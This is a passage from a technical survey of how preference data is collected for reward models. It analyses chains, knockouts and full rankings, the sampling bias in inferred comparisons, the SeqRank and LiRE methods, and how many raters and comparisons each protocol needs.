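| A, B, C | prefers A | prefers B |
| B, A, C | prefers A | prefers B |
| A, C, B | prefers A | unknown |
| C, A, B | prefers A | unknown |
| B, C, A | prefers A | unknown |
| C, B, A | prefers A | unknown |

The twelve cases are equally common. Eight of them reveal a preference, and B wins in two of those, so the estimate is 1/4.

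The two kinds of rater compare A and B at different rates. A rater who ranks C last always compares them, because C never eliminates either one. A rater who ranks C first compares them only if they open the chain, because otherwise C eliminates one before it can meet the other. Shuffling the order doesn't help, since the table already gives every order equal weight. By symmetry, B also appears to win only a quarter of its comparisons with C, so the compromise item appears to lose clearly to both of the others when it actually ties with each.

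Ouaguenouni and colleagues present this as a bias in comparisons inferred by transitivity, and they label four of the first rater's six answers as inferred. But that rater compares A with B directly in all six orders, so an organiser who infers nothing and counts every comparison in each chain gets the same wrong estimate. Genuine inferences can also bias the estimate, because in a three-item chain they occur only when the last item beats the winner of the first two, which depends on the rater's ranking.

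They conclude that only the prefix winners are unbiased. This is right for raw counts, but an organiser who shuffled the orders can also correct the counts by weighting them. Raters for whom C wins the whole chain reveal their preference between A and B in a third of the orders, so each of their answers should count three times. Everyone else always reveals it, so their answers count once. In the table, the two answers for B then count as six, the same as for A, so the estimate is 1/2.

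With this correction, a longer chain somewhat reduces the number of raters needed. In the mixed population, weighted three-item chains estimate pairwise shares as precisely as opening pairs alone would with 1.8 times as many raters. Giving each rater two separate pairs would take the same effort and do slightly better, matching the precision of twice as many raters. The correction is harder to apply to chains of more than three items, because the chance of seeing a given pair can depend on parts of the ranking that the rater never reveals. The organiser has to leave out the answers for which this happens.

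Real data sets contain chains too. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes a web application in which users type a prompt, see two generated images and choose one or declare a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, so a session is a chain with no fixed length. The first release contained over 500,000 of these comparisons as separate examples, and the second, according to *FestDPO* (2026), contains 851,293. Every image that survives a round has already won a comparison, so the pairs are not a random sample of all pairs of images. The test set contains one comparison from each of a thousand prompts by different users, so no two test comparisons come from the same chain.

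### Knockout tournaments

A knockout also finds the best of k items in k − 1 comparisons. With four items, the rater compares A with B and C with D, and then compares the two winners. This gives two samples of degree 2 and one of degree 4, whereas a chain gives one each of degrees 2, 3 and 4. With eight items, a knockout finds the best of each of four pairs, of two sets of four, and of the full set.

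In both formats, the winner of each comparison is the rater's favourite among the items that could have reached it. The sample is unbiased if the organiser fixed that set of items beforehand. A tournament that pairs items according to their earlier results breaks this condition.

An ordinary knockout over four or eight items therefore can't measure rank variance, but an organiser can design a bracket to give the shares they want. For example, six items can form two groups of three, with a short chain in each group and a final between the winners. The five comparisons give two samples of degree 2, two of degree 3 and one of degree 6.

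Ouaguenouni and colleagues assume that raters never make mistakes. If raters do make mistakes, it also matters how many comparisons an item has to win. In a chain, the first two items have to win every comparison and the last item only one. Suppose the best of eight items wins each comparison with probability 0.9. It wins the chain 48% of the time if it comes first and 90% of the time if it comes last, with an average of 65% over all positions. In a knockout it always has to win three comparisons, and it succeeds 73% of the time.

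### SeqRank: chains for training robots

Researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning also ask people to compare segments, which are short recordings of a robot's behaviour. The usual method draws two new segments for each comparison. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes SeqRank, which carries one segment over from earlier comparisons. N comparisons then involve N + 1 segments instead of 2N, and transitivity supplies labels for some pairs that the rater never compared.

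SeqRank has two variants. In the sequential variant, the rater compares each new segment with the one just before it. In the root variant, the rater compares each new segment with the best one so far, which makes the session a chain.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten segments whose true rewards, in order of appearance, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Both variants take nine comparisons. The sequential variant allows inferences only within a run of steadily rising or falling rewards, such as 8, 6, 4, 3, and yields labels for 15 of the 45 possible pairs. The root variant yields 26. For example, when the segment worth 9 beats the one worth 8, it must also be better than the seven segments ranked below 8.

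The average yield of the root variant is easy to derive for segments in random order. The nth segment is the best so far with probability 1/n, and it then ranks above all n − 1 earlier ones. Otherwise it loses to the current best, and the rater's answer settles only that pair. The expected number of new labels is

$$\frac{1}{n}(n-1)+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which approaches two labels per comparison. Short sessions gain less, with an average of 1.57 for ten segments and 1.92 for a hundred.

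For the sequential variant, Hwang and colleagues give a limit of 1/(e − 2), or about 1.39, which appears slightly too low. The rewards of j segments in a row rise or fall steadily with probability 2/j!, and summing this over all j ≥ 2 gives 2(e − 2), or about 1.44. For four segments, averaging over all 24 orders gives 3.75 labels, while their formula gives 3.72.

The extra labels follow from answers the organiser already has, so they are not independent evidence. Hwang and colleagues address this by deriving limits on how far the reward model's error on new pairs can exceed its error in training. During training, the limit shrinks at the same rate for the root variant as for ordinary pairs, but more slowly for the sequential variant.

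They tested SeqRank mainly in simulation, where a program played the rater and always chose the segment with the higher true reward. All methods received the same number of comparisons for a given task, from 200 to 40,000 depending on the task. These are averages over ten training runs:

| Task | Ordinary pairs | Sequential variant | Root variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, reward | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 |
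| Cheetah, reward | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 |
| Quadruped, reward | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 |
| Humanoid, reward | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 |
| Hopper, reward | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 |
| Six manipulation tasks, mean success | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |

Hwang and colleagues report that the root variant improved locomotion results by an average of 29%. This figure is the increase in total reward over the five tasks, and the quadruped accounts for nearly two thirds of it. The walker improved by 5% and the cheetah by 7%. Results for the quadruped varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 184 for ordinary pairs and 274 for the root variant. The root variant had the highest average success rate in every manipulation task, such as opening a door or a drawer. The sequential variant barely improved on ordinary pairs overall and did worse at sweeping an object into a hole, succeeding 55.7% of the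 time against 68.4%.

The root variant also did best on a physical robot arm that had to place a block at a target position. After 800 comparisons, the arm succeeded in 50.5% of attempts with the root variant, 41.0% with the sequential variant and 34.4% with ordinary pairs.

In another experiment, 35 people trained the simulated cheetah. Five started from scratch and made 200 comparisons, and their rewards were 47.7% higher with the root variant than with ordinary pairs, though five people are too few to make that figure precise. The other 30 made 20 comparisons each to adjust a model that had already learned from simulated answers. Participants also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, where higher scores meant less stress. The averages were 2.20 for ordinary pairs, 3.00 for the sequential variant and 3.93 for the root variant, and people said it was convenient to compare each new segment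 with their favourite so far. This suggests that the same number of comparisons can be more tiring in one variant than in another, which the load λ does not capture.

SeqRank still leaves much of the order unknown. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that SeqRank's ranked lists separate segments into fewer than three levels on average, compared with about nine for a method that builds full rankings.

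### Consistent raters and biased shares

For a single rater with a consistent order, such as the simulated rater in SeqRank, every inferred label is correct. All the labels also describe the same order, so the reward model gets no false information, whichever pairs the session reveals.

A rater's mistake produces more wrong labels in a chain protocol than with ordinary pairs. Suppose that, in the root variant's session with ten segments, the rater wrongly prefers the segment worth 3 to the one worth 8. The organiser then infers that the segment worth 3 is also better than those worth 4, 5 and 6. When the segment worth 7 beats the one worth 3 in the next comparison, the organiser infers that 7 is better than 8, which brings the number of wrong labels from the one mistake to five.

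With several raters, transitivity is reliable only within one person's answers, so the organiser needs to record who gave each answer. The Pick-a-Pic dataset includes this information, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses it to fit separate reward models for the 631 users with the most comparisons.

The bias remains if the organiser keeps separate records but later pools the labels. Suppose the split population goes through three-item sessions with the root variant, with all six orders used equally often. Each label matches the preference of the person who gave it. But B still appears to lose three quarters of its comparisons with A and with C, for the reason given earlier, while A and C split theirs evenly. A Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled labels puts B's score about 1.1 below the other two. With a random sample of pairs, all three would have the same score.

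## Ranking protocols: ordering the whole set

A ranking query shows how each rater orders every pair of its items, so it avoids the bias from counting every answer in a chain. However, each rater has to make more comparisons.

Suppose a rater would rank five responses B, D, A, E, C, from best to worst. The organiser can find this order by binary insertion, the method described earlier that adds one response to the list at a time. If the list has an even length, the rater first compares the new response with the upper of the two middle responses.

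| New response | Answers | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B | B beats A | B, A |
| C | B beats C, A beats C | B, A, C |
| D | D beats A, B beats D | B, D, A, C |
| E | D beats E, A beats E, E beats C | B, D, A, E, C |

This takes eight comparisons, the worst case for five items. Merge-insertion, the method that Ford and Johnson published, needs at most seven:

1. The rater compares A with B and C with D. B and D win.
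2. The rater compares the two winners, and B beats D. The order so far is B, D, C, with A somewhere below B.
3. The rater places E in the list B, D, C. It loses to D and beats C, which gives B, D, E, C.
4. The rater places A. It must go below B, so only D, E and C remain to be checked. A beats E and loses to D, which completes the order.

Merge-insertion saves comparisons by having the rater search lists of three, seven or fifteen items as often as possible. A new item has four possible places in a list of three, and two comparisons can distinguish at most four outcomes. In binary insertion, E has five possible places in a list of four, so two comparisons are not always enough.

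No method can guarantee a full ranking of five items in fewer than seven comparisons, because five items have 120 possible orders and six comparisons can distinguish only 64. The two methods are closer on average, with binary insertion taking 7.07 comparisons and merge-insertion 6.93 if all orders are equally likely. Merge-insertion is therefore more useful to an organiser who has promised raters a maximum number of comparisons than to one who pays for each comparison.

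Merge-insertion matches the bound of log₂(k!), rounded up, for every set of up to eleven items. For some larger sets, no method can reach the bound. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) shows by exhaustive computer search that sets of 16, 17 and 18 items take 46, 50 and 54 comparisons, one more than the bound in each case. Ouaguenouni and colleagues use the bound to choose the largest ranking that fits a given load. With a limit of 29 comparisons, their rule would allow a ranking of twelve items, which can take 30.

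### What one ranking reveals

A rater's favourite in any subset is the item they rank highest. The rater above, for example, prefers A among A, C and E. Five items have ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four and one set of five, so ordering them with seven comparisons gives 26 samples, one for each subset. A chain over the same items takes four comparisons and gives four samples.

A ranking of k items gives one sample for each subset of ℓ items, or $\binom{k}{\ell}$ samples of degree ℓ. A ranking of all ten items gives one sample for each of the 1,013 rows of the plurality matrix.

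The samples are unbiased because the organiser chose the items beforehand and learns the favourite in every subset, however the rater ranks the items. In the split population, every rater reveals a preference on all three pairs, so B correctly wins half of its comparisons.

Bias can return if some raters stop early and the organiser keeps their answers. Binary insertion is less vulnerable to this than merge-insertion. A rater who stops after placing the fourth item has fully ranked four items that the organiser chose in advance. If the rater stops after the same number of comparisons in merge-insertion, the pairs whose order the organiser knows depend on the rater's preferences.

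### How many raters a ranking protocol needs

As with chains, the organiser wants T samples for each of the $\binom{m}{\ell}$ subsets, and the formula for T is the same. N raters who each rank k items supply $N\binom{k}{\ell}$ samples in total. If the organiser spreads these evenly over the subsets, then

$$N\binom{k}{\ell}=\binom{m}{\ell}T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N=\frac{\binom{m}{\ell}\,T}{\binom{k}{\ell}}.$$

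For shares of degree 3 among ten items, with ε and δ both at 0.05, T is 1,915 and three-item chains need 229,800 raters. A ranking of five items covers ten triples, so the number of raters falls to 22,980, but the load rises from two comparisons to seven. If everyone ranks all ten items, 1,915 raters are enough, with a load of 22 comparisons.

The simplest way to spread the rankings evenly is to use all 252 sets of five items equally often. Each triple belongs to 21 of these sets, so 92 raters per set give each triple 1,932 samples. This takes 23,184 raters, slightly more than the formula gives, because each set needs a whole number of raters.

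Ouaguenouni and colleagues' protocol instead draws a set at random for each rater. With 22,980 raters, the least sampled triple then falls about 100 short of the required 1,915 samples, as it did with chains, which widens its margin of error from 0.05 to about 0.051. To be 95% sure that every triple gets enough samples, the organiser needs about 24,700 raters, 8% more. The remaining 5% risk of a shortfall is in addition to the 5% that δ already allows. Random assignment makes no difference when everyone ranks all ten items, because there is only one set to assign.

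### Why correlated samples are still enough

Samples from the same ranking are closely related. Of the ten triples in a ranking of five items, the first-place item wins six, the second-place item three and the third-place item one. Ouaguenouni and colleagues incorrectly call these samples independent in their main text, but the guarantee doesn't depend on independence.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one share at a time, such as the share of people who put B first among A, B and C. Each rater supplies at most one observation of that share, and raters are independent of each other. The union bound, which combines the shares, holds whether or not their errors are independent.

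The correlation does matter when the organiser adds shares together, as in a Borda score. Suppose all orders of ten responses are equally common. If 1,000 raters each rank all ten, they make at most 22,000 comparisons, and the standard error of a response's Borda score is 0.091. If 22,000 raters instead compare one pair each, spread evenly over the 45 pairs, the standard error is 0.068.

Separate pairs do better here, although rankings estimate each pairwise share more precisely. Someone who ranks a response first prefers it to all nine others, so if the sample has a few too many such people, all nine of its shares are too high. With separate pairs, different people supply the nine shares, so the errors partly cancel. But separate pairs require 22 times as many raters. To calculate a margin of error from rankings, the organiser should count each rater as one observation, rather than counting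 each answer inferred from the ranking separately.

### Two versions of the formula

Ouaguenouni and colleagues state their result for rankings twice, and the versions disagree. Theorem 4.5, in the main text, considers rankings whose size equals the degree, k. It gives the number of raters as

$$\binom{m}{k}\,T\cdot\frac{1}{k\log k}.$$

Theorem B.4 in the appendix instead divides by $\binom{k}{\ell}$, as in the derivation above. This coefficient is 1 when the size of the ranking equals the degree, so ranking three items needs as many raters as a three-item chain.

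The appendix formula is correct. With logarithms to base 2, the main-text formula gives only about 48,300 raters for estimating shares of degree 3 among ten items. But a ranking of three items contains just one triple, so each triple would get about 400 samples instead of 1,915, and the margin of error would more than double, to 0.11. Dividing by k log k, which is roughly the number of comparisons in a ranking, would make sense only if each comparison supplied a separate sample of degree k. The sample count given in the main text just before the theorem is correct.

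Theorem B.4 also limits the load to m − 1 comparisons, which would rule out ranking all ten items. The proof needs this limit only for chains, since a chain over m items never takes more than m − 1 comparisons.

### LiRE: ranked lists for training robots

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (LiRE), by Heewoong Choi and colleagues, uses binary insertion to train reward models for robots. LiRE is the method mentioned earlier whose lists had more levels than SeqRank's. "Offline" means that the robot learns only from behaviour recorded before training.

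Each list starts with one segment. The rater compares a new segment with one from the middle of the list and says whether the new one is better, worse or equal. If they are equal, the new segment joins the other's group. Otherwise the search continues in the better or worse half of the list, until the segment joins a group or forms a new one. After 100 comparisons, the organiser starts another list. Every pair of segments in a list then becomes a training example for the reward model, and a tie counts as half a win for each.

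LiRE yields an average of 11.3 labels per comparison, compared with 2.2 for SeqRank and one for ordinary pairs. But 100 LiRE comparisons cover only about 47 segments, while 100 ordinary pairs would cover 200. Without the option to call segments equal, LiRE would cover even fewer, because 100 comparisons are only enough to guarantee a full order of 26 segments.

A ranked list also gives some information about how strongly the rater prefers one segment to another. If the rater ranks C above B and B above A, the difference between C and A must be larger than the difference between C and B. Pairs that share no segments don't give this information directly, although a reward model can still learn some of it from similar segments in other pairs.

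Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a box and pulling a lever, using a program that knew the true rewards in place of a human rater. They collected new recordings because robots can learn to perform well from some older sets even with a wrong reward, which would hide a poor reward model. On the new box-closing recordings, robots trained with the true reward succeeded in 93% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for those trained with a constant reward of zero.

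They also changed how the reward model converts rewards into probabilities. The standard Bradley–Terry model uses the exponential of a segment's reward as its strength. LiRE uses the reward itself, which they call a linear score function. These are the average success rates over the eight tasks with 500 comparisons:

| Score function and length of training | Ordinary pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
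| Exponential, 300 passes through the data | 40.4% | 50.3% | 45.9% |
| Linear, 300 passes | 53.7% | 61.8% | 74.8% |
| Exponential, 5,000 passes | 56.7% | – | 74.6% |

LiRE did slightly worse than SeqRank with the standard score function and short training, but better with the linear function or when the standard model trained for longer. Ranking therefore seems to help, but much of the gap between LiRE in its usual form and the standard version of ordinary pairwise comparison comes from the score function.

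The comparison may also understate what SeqRank can do. Choi and colleagues quote the theoretical yield of its sequential variant, and the short lists they report, averaging 2.3 levels, also fit that variant. In the SeqRank paper's tests, the root variant did much better than the sequential one.

Longer lists generally worked better. In the two tasks where Choi and colleagues varied the length, one list of 500 comparisons gave the highest success rates, 99.3% for pulling a lever and 77.7% for pressing a button. Five lists of 100 gave 95.7% and 67.2%, although the results for the button varied widely between runs. In a task that involved sweeping an object, however, LiRE succeeded 75.9% of the time after 1,000 comparisons, compared with 90.8% for ordinary pairs with the standard score function.

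Choi and colleagues also tried training on whole lists instead of pairs, which lowered the average success rate with 500 comparisons from 74.8% to 67.0%. Their method fitted only each segment's chance of coming first in a random group of ten, not the full Plackett–Luce probability of the order, so the drop does not necessarily contradict the theoretical result that fitting whole rankings makes better use of large samples.

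The only test with human answers used a single rater, one of the researchers, who made 200 comparisons with each method for the button task. With the linear function, the success rates were 43.3% for ordinary pairs, 74.1% for SeqRank and 90.7% for LiRE.

### How one wrong answer spreads

A sort skips every question whose answer follows from earlier ones, so later answers can't correct a mistake. If each answer is independently right with probability 0.9, merge-insertion gets the full order right about 48% of the time for five items and about 10% of the time for ten.

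Suppose the rater with the order B, D, A, E, C makes one mistake in binary insertion, choosing A over B in the first comparison, and answers everything else correctly. D then loses to B and beats C, so the organiser places it below both A and B. The final list is A, B, D, E, C, which puts A above D although the rater prefers D and never compared the two. The one wrong answer reverses two of the ten pairs and changes the favourite in five of the ten triples.

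The damage also depends on when in the search a mistake happens. Suppose a rater has correctly ranked nine items and adds a tenth that is better than all of them. If the rater wrongly ranks it below the fifth item in the first comparison, correct answers after that put it in sixth place, below five items it should beat. If the mistake comes in the last comparison, with the top item, the new item ends up second and only one pair is wrong. Mistakes between items of nearly equal quality do less harm, because the new item still lands close to its proper place.

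A reward model can tolerate many such mistakes, because it is trained on thousands of labels and needs only a roughly correct order. When Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the simulated rater's answers, LiRE lost less performance than ordinary pairs. When both used the linear function in the lever task, LiRE with 30% wrong answers did better than ordinary pairs with none. An organiser who wants each person's exact ranking can tolerate far fewer mistakes.

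The organiser also gets no warning of mistakes, because answers in a sort can never contradict each other. Comparing all 45 pairs of ten items can expose an inconsistent rater, though it seems wasteful if raters make no mistakes. The organiser can check consistency with fewer comparisons by finishing the sort and then asking about a few pairs whose order they have only inferred. Each of these questions adds one comparison.

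### Ties, loops and questions that depend on earlier answers

A rater who judges responses on several qualities can give inconsistent answers without making a mistake, for example by preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for tone. Binary insertion still produces a ranking, but the order depends on which pair the rater compares first. If the rater starts with A and B, the list is A, B, and C goes to the top because it beats A. If the rater starts with B and C, A ends up at the top, and if the rater starts with C and A, B does. In each case the item inserted last is ranked highest, and the organiser sees a consistent order.

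Ties cause a similar problem. If the rater has to choose between two equally good responses, the sort treats the choice as a real preference and uses it to place other items. Letting the rater answer "equal" helps, but the sort then assumes that if A equals B and B equals C, A equals C. This is often false because small differences can add up.

It is false even for the simulated rater in LiRE, which calls two segments equal if their total rewards differ by less than 12.5. Suppose three segments are worth 100, 110 and 120. If the 110 segment enters the list first, the other two join its group, and the training data label them as equal even though the rater would prefer 120 to 100 if asked. If the 100 and 120 segments enter first, they form separate groups, and the 110 segment joins whichever it is compared with first. Choi and colleagues found that LiRE did worse when the rater called more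 pairs equal. With a threshold of 25, it was no better than ordinary pairs in the button task.

Because each question depends on the last answer, the organiser also needs software that chooses comparisons during the session. A printed questionnaire or a batch of pairs sent out in advance cannot do this. Choi and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation of LiRE, since ordinary pairs can go to many raters at once. Different raters can still build separate lists in parallel. If they share one list, the organiser is applying transitivity across people, and the ranking would not show a loop in the majority's preferences.

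## The Pareto frontier between load and number of queries

Suppose an organiser wants every share of degree 3 among ten responses, with ε and δ both at 0.05. Each of the 120 triples needs 1,915 samples, for a total of 229,800. N is this total divided by the number of triples that one query covers, and B is N times the load.

| Query | Triples covered | Load λ | Queries N | Total comparisons B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
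| Chain of three | 1 | 2 | 229,800 | 459,600 |
| Ranking of three | 1 | 3 | 229,800 | 689,400 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 5 | 57,450 | 287,250 |
| Ranking of five | 10 | 7 | 22,980 | 160,860 |
| Ranking of six | 20 | 10 | 11,490 | 114,900 |
| Ranking of seven | 35 | 13 | 6,566 | 85,358 |
| Ranking of eight | 56 | 16 | 4,104 | 65,664 |
| Ranking of nine | 84 | 19 | 2,736 | 51,984 |
| Ranking of ten | 120 | 22 | 1,915 | 42,130 |

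As before, N is also the number of raters, and the loads for rankings are the worst cases for merge-insertion. The table assumes that the organiser spreads the sets evenly over the triples.

Extra load saves the most raters when the load is small. Moving from chains of three to rankings of four adds three comparisons per rater and reduces the number of raters needed by 172,350, or 57,450 for each added comparison. The saving per added comparison falls to 17,235 raters in the move from four items to five, 3,830 from five to six, and 274 in the last step, from nine to ten.

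The proportional saving also shrinks. Up to rankings of five, each added comparison cuts the number of raters by about 37%, but by the last step the cut is 11%. An organiser with no strong preference about load could therefore consider rankings of five first, since they need a tenth as many raters as chains of three and about a third as many comparisons in total.

Below the second row of the table, N and B fall together. Rankings of ten need the fewest raters and the fewest comparisons, so they are cheapest whether the organiser pays per rater, per comparison or both. The only reason to choose shorter rankings is the load on raters, who may refuse long queries, charge more for each comparison in them or answer them less carefully. The table leaves out all three effects.

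### The published frontier and a correction

Ouaguenouni and colleagues describe the frontier for any number of items and any degree in Corollary A.2 of their paper. They measure cost by load and total comparisons, and the corollary makes three claims:

1. The lowest possible load is ℓ − 1, and a chain over ℓ items achieves it. For degrees of 3 or more, no ranking has a load this low.
2. As rankings grow from ℓ items to all m, the load rises and the total comparisons fall. For degree 3 or more, the chain and all of these rankings are Pareto-optimal.
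3. If a pool of n raters is large enough for the chain, the chain is the feasible protocol with the lowest load. Otherwise it is the smallest ranking that covers enough subsets for n raters to supply all the samples.

The second claim is wrong for the smallest ranking. A ranking of three and a chain of three each cover one triple, so both need 229,800 raters. But the ranking has a load of 3 and takes 689,400 comparisons in total, while the chain has a load of 2 and takes 459,600. The chain is therefore better on both measures that the corollary uses.

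The correction does not appear in the paper, but it follows from the paper's formulas and holds for every degree of 3 or more. The proof compares the rankings with each other and shows that the chain has a lower load than any of them, but it does not compare the chain's total with the total for a ranking of ℓ items.

Ranking three items takes an average of 8/3 comparisons if all orders are equally common. Using this average instead of the worst case gives a total of 612,800 comparisons, still a third more than for the chain.

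The third claim's rule for a fixed pool is unaffected. If there are too few raters for the chain, each rater has to cover more than one subset, so the rule selects a ranking of at least ℓ + 1 items.

The corollary's further claim that ranking all m items gives the lowest total is false when the degree equals the number of items. For example, to estimate the share of people who put each response first among all ten, the organiser needs 1,199 raters with either format, but chains take 10,791 comparisons and rankings take 26,378.

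For pairwise shares, the corollary treats the ranking of three differently:

| Query | Load λ | Queries N | Total comparisons B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 73,710 | 73,710 |
| Ranking of three | 3 | 24,570 | 73,710 |
| Ranking of four | 5 | 12,285 | 61,425 |
| Ranking of ten | 22 | 1,638 | 36,036 |

The corollary correctly excludes the ranking of three here, but only because it uses the total number of comparisons instead of the number of raters. Giving each rater three separate pairs matches the ranking exactly on all three measures.

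### Why a large pool does not make chains cheap

Ouaguenouni and colleagues also compare chains with rankings for ten items, using simulated raters from a population in which all orders are equally common. Their chart plots the number of raters required against the maximum load for degrees 2 to 5, and highlights the protocol that needs fewer comparisons in total at each combination. They conclude that chains are best when raters can bear only a low load or when many raters are available, and rankings are best otherwise.

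The part about low loads agrees with the formulas. For degree 3, a chain of three uses fewer comparisons in total than any ranking with a load of 4 or less. Rankings start to use fewer at a load of 5, when raters can order four items. The same change happens at a load of 7 for degree 4 and 10 for degree 5.

The part about large pools holds only if the organiser wants the lowest load. With a million people available, the organiser can use chains of three, but these still take 459,600 comparisons, while 1,915 people ranking all ten responses take 42,130. A larger pool doesn't change either total. The rule for a fixed pool recommends the chains because it minimises load.

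An online platform with many visitors may still prefer chains. Unpaid visitors who answer two quick questions might leave if they had to answer twenty-two, in which case the number of questions per visitor matters more than the total number of comparisons.

### Better queries outside the two families

The frontier so far includes only single chains and full rankings. Other queries can do better. The examples below again follow from arithmetic rather than from the paper.

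Each rater could instead be given two separate chains of three, for a load of 4 and 114,900 raters. The samples for any one triple still come from different people, so the guarantee is unchanged. Compared with the table's single chains and rankings, this is a new efficient point in load and number of raters. The total stays at 459,600 comparisons, so an organiser who counts only load and total comparisons gains nothing.

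Four comparisons are better used to find a rater's best and second-best items out of four, which is all the organiser needs to know the rater's favourite in every triple. The best item is the favourite in the three triples that contain it, and the second best is the favourite in the remaining one.

Suppose a rater ranks four responses C, A, D, B from best to worst:

1. The rater compares A with B, and A wins.
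2. The rater compares C with D, and C wins.
3. The rater compares the winners, and C beats A, so C is the best of the four.
4. The second best must have lost directly to C, so it is either A or D. The rater compares them, and A wins.

The rater's favourite is therefore C in every triple that includes C, and A in the remaining triple of A, B and D. The organiser learns all four favourites whatever the rater's ranking is, so there is no selection bias.

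This query needs 57,450 raters, the same as a ranking of four, but its load is 4 instead of 5 and it takes 229,800 comparisons instead of 287,250. It therefore dominates the ranking of four. It also dominates two separate chains, which have the same load but need twice as many raters. The opening comparisons, A with B and C with D, also give unbiased samples of two pairs. If the organiser spreads these evenly, each of the 45 pairs gets about 2,550 samples, more than the 1,638 that pairwise shares require. The same raters can therefore supply both degrees that rank variance uses.

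With five items, leaving the last two unordered saves no comparisons. The organiser still needs the top three in order, and there are 60 possible results. After the first comparison, 33 of these remain possible, whichever item wins. Five more comparisons can distinguish only 32 results, so the query can take seven in total, as many as a full ranking. For six to ten items, the saving is at most one comparison, because ignoring the order of the last two only halves the number of possible results.

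Organisers can also combine different queries. A rater who finds the best two of four responses and then completes a chain over another triple makes six comparisons and covers five triples. This combination needs 45,960 raters and fills part of the gap between loads of 4 and 7.

At a load of 3, a chain over four items can help if the organiser shuffles the order and weights the answers, as described earlier for pairs. If the winner belongs to a given triple, it is also that triple's favourite. If the winner is the fourth item, the chain reveals the triple's favourite only when the fourth item came last. This happens in a quarter of orders, so the organiser must count those answers four times. When all rankings are equally common, about 100,500 raters then give the same precision as 229,800 ordinary chains of three. But the organiser can't rely on this saving. If everyone ranks the same three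 items at the bottom, the estimates for that triple are no more precise than those from the same number of ordinary chains.

Once the query for the best two of four is included, the efficient options in the table are the chain of three, the best two of four, and rankings of five or more. Nobody has shown that these are the best possible queries at every load, and the combined queries above add points between them.

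### Choosing a protocol

Some organisers start with a cap on load and choose the largest query that fits, since larger queries need fewer raters. A cap of 1 rules out shares of degree 3. Caps of 2 and 3 allow a chain of three, a cap of 4 allows the best two of four, and a cap of 8 allows a ranking of five. With a cap of 12, raters can rank six responses in at most ten comparisons. The organiser could use the remaining two comparisons for a chain over a separate triple, but this reduces the number of raters by only 5%, from 11,490 to 10,943. Those two comparisons may be more useful for the consistency check described earlier.

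If the real limit is time, the organiser can measure minutes instead of counting comparisons. *Beyond Labels* (2026) takes a similar approach, choosing queries by their expected information per unit of effort or response time.

Other organisers have a fixed pool of raters and want to burden each of them as little as possible. With 20,000 raters, each person has to cover at least 229,800 / 20,000, or about 11.5 triples. A ranking of five covers only ten, and adding a chain of three brings the total to just eleven, in nine comparisons. The organiser therefore needs rankings of six, with a load of 10.

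Rankings of six need only 11,490 of the 20,000 raters, and the organiser can use the others in several ways:

- If all 20,000 rank six responses, the margin of error falls from 0.05 to about 0.038.
- If 2,980 people rank six responses and 17,020 rank five, the samples are just enough for the original margin. The maximum load is still 10, but 85% of raters make at most seven comparisons.
- If everyone ranks five responses, the maximum load falls to 7 and the margin rises to about 0.054.

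The last option would suit many projects, since few decisions depend on the difference between 0.05 and 0.054. It is worth checking how close the next smaller query comes to the target before asking people to do more.

An organiser who pays for each comparison may instead have a fixed total. With 100,000 comparisons, rankings of seven or more reach the target, while smaller queries do not. The total needed for a given accuracy falls as the rankings grow, so the same 100,000 comparisons give quite different margins of error:

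| Query | Load λ | Raters | Samples per triple | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 2 | 50,000 | 417 | 0.107 |
| Best two of four | 4 | 25,000 | 833 | 0.076 |
| Ranking of five | 7 | 14,285 | 1,190 | 0.063 |
| Ranking of seven | 13 | 7,692 | 2,244 | 0.046 |
| Ranking of ten | 22 | 4,545 | 4,545 | 0.032 |

The margin is more than three times as wide for chains as for full rankings. To match the full rankings, the organiser would have to buy about eleven times as many comparisons. The advantage of full rankings depends on raters answering the twenty-second comparison as carefully as the second.

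Finally, if fewer than 1,915 raters are available, even full rankings do not give the guarantee. Asking the same raters for more comparisons doesn't help, because a full ranking already includes their favourite in every triple. With 1,000 raters who rank all ten responses, the margin of error is about 0.069, and with 200 it is about 0.155.

If only one share matters and the organiser names it in advance, the guarantee has to cover only that share, and 738 raters are enough for a margin of 0.05. Estimating a single summary statistic can take even fewer. Suppose 200 people rank all ten responses and all orders are equally common in the population. The true rank variance of each response is then 8.25, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.51, or 6%. Two hundred raters are too few to measure all 360 shares well, but they may be enough to show which responses divide people most, if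 the differences are large.

The number of rankings needed also depends on whether the pool is a sample or the whole population. If the organiser wants to know what the 1,000 employees of one company think, the correction for small populations described earlier reduces the requirement to 658 full rankings. If all 1,000 answer, the shares are exact. But if the employees stand in for the wider public, 1,000 is too few, and even a larger sample from one company may not represent the public.

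### How the number of raters grows

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of raters needed, so the organiser must increase the load on each rater to keep that number fixed. With 22,980 raters, a margin of 0.025 requires each person to cover 40 triples instead of 10. A ranking needs at least eight items to cover that many, which raises the load from 7 to 16.

The effect of adding items depends on whether the size of the query grows with them. With 20 responses instead of ten, there are 1,140 triples instead of 120, and each needs 2,366 samples:

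| Query | Raters for 10 responses | Raters for 20 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three | 229,800 | 2,697,240 |
| Ranking of five | 22,980 | 269,724 |
| Ranking of all responses | 1,915 | 2,366 |

Doubling the number of responses requires nearly twelve times as many raters if the query stays the same size. If each rater instead ranks all the responses, only 24% more raters are needed, but the load rises from 22 to 62. The exact minimum load of a full ranking is now known for every set of up to 22 items, with the results for 16, 17 and 18 items coming from Stober and Weiß.

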